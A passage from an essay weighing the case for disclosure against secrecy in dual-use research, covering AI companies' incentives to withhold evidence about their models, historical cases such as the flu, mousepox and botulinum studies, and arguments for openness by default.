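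AI companies have an additional motive to withhold evidence about their models, because they sell them. They also hold most of this evidence and decide which of it is too dangerous to publish. A company could use a sincere concern about misuse to justify hiding an embarrassing failure, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason lay behind the decision. Shevlane and Dafoe recognise that openness lets the public see some of what laboratories are doing, which people need in order to hold them accountable.

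Secrecy also leaves errors uncorrected. A scientist who misunderstands a frightening result and thinks it too dangerous to share will not hear from the colleague who could correct the mistake. Others may then base policies on that result without being able to examine it. The botulinum researchers made their caution public, so their colleagues at least knew there was something to check.

Some threats do not come from attackers. In the flu case, Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors", since withholding the results could help a natural strain spread unnoticed. In the mousepox case, the Australian government worried that researchers who had not seen the warning could cause an accident. In 2005 the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how an attacker could poison the milk supply. The journal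 published it anyway, arguing in an editorial that the public should know of the danger and that free inquiry ultimately makes people safer.

Controls may also fail to reach the people who matter most. Ron Atlas, a biologist who helped write an influential US report on dual-use research, told Holtcamp that the United States can classify only its own research. Strict rules in one country could hold back its honest scientists while people elsewhere continued the work.

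Finally, norms of truthful reporting are valuable and fragile, and each convenient exception could make the next one easier. Bostrom thinks this risk, itself an information hazard, may be the best argument for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry. At the workshop, Anthony Gitter took the milder position that science should be open by default and that anyone who wants controlled access should have a very specific need for it.

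The arguments for disclosure are strongest for test methods, error rates and the existence of a danger, because many people can use that information to correct mistakes or prepare. They are weaker for a hazardous design, which few defenders may need but an attacker could use directly. The flu papers show that this distinction does not always hold, since health agencies wanted the details that the board had tried to remove.

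Even when critics need the hazardous material, it may not have to be public. Other laboratories received the bacteria privately, ran their own tests, and showed that the botulinum claims were wrong, though their reassessment did not appear until 2016.
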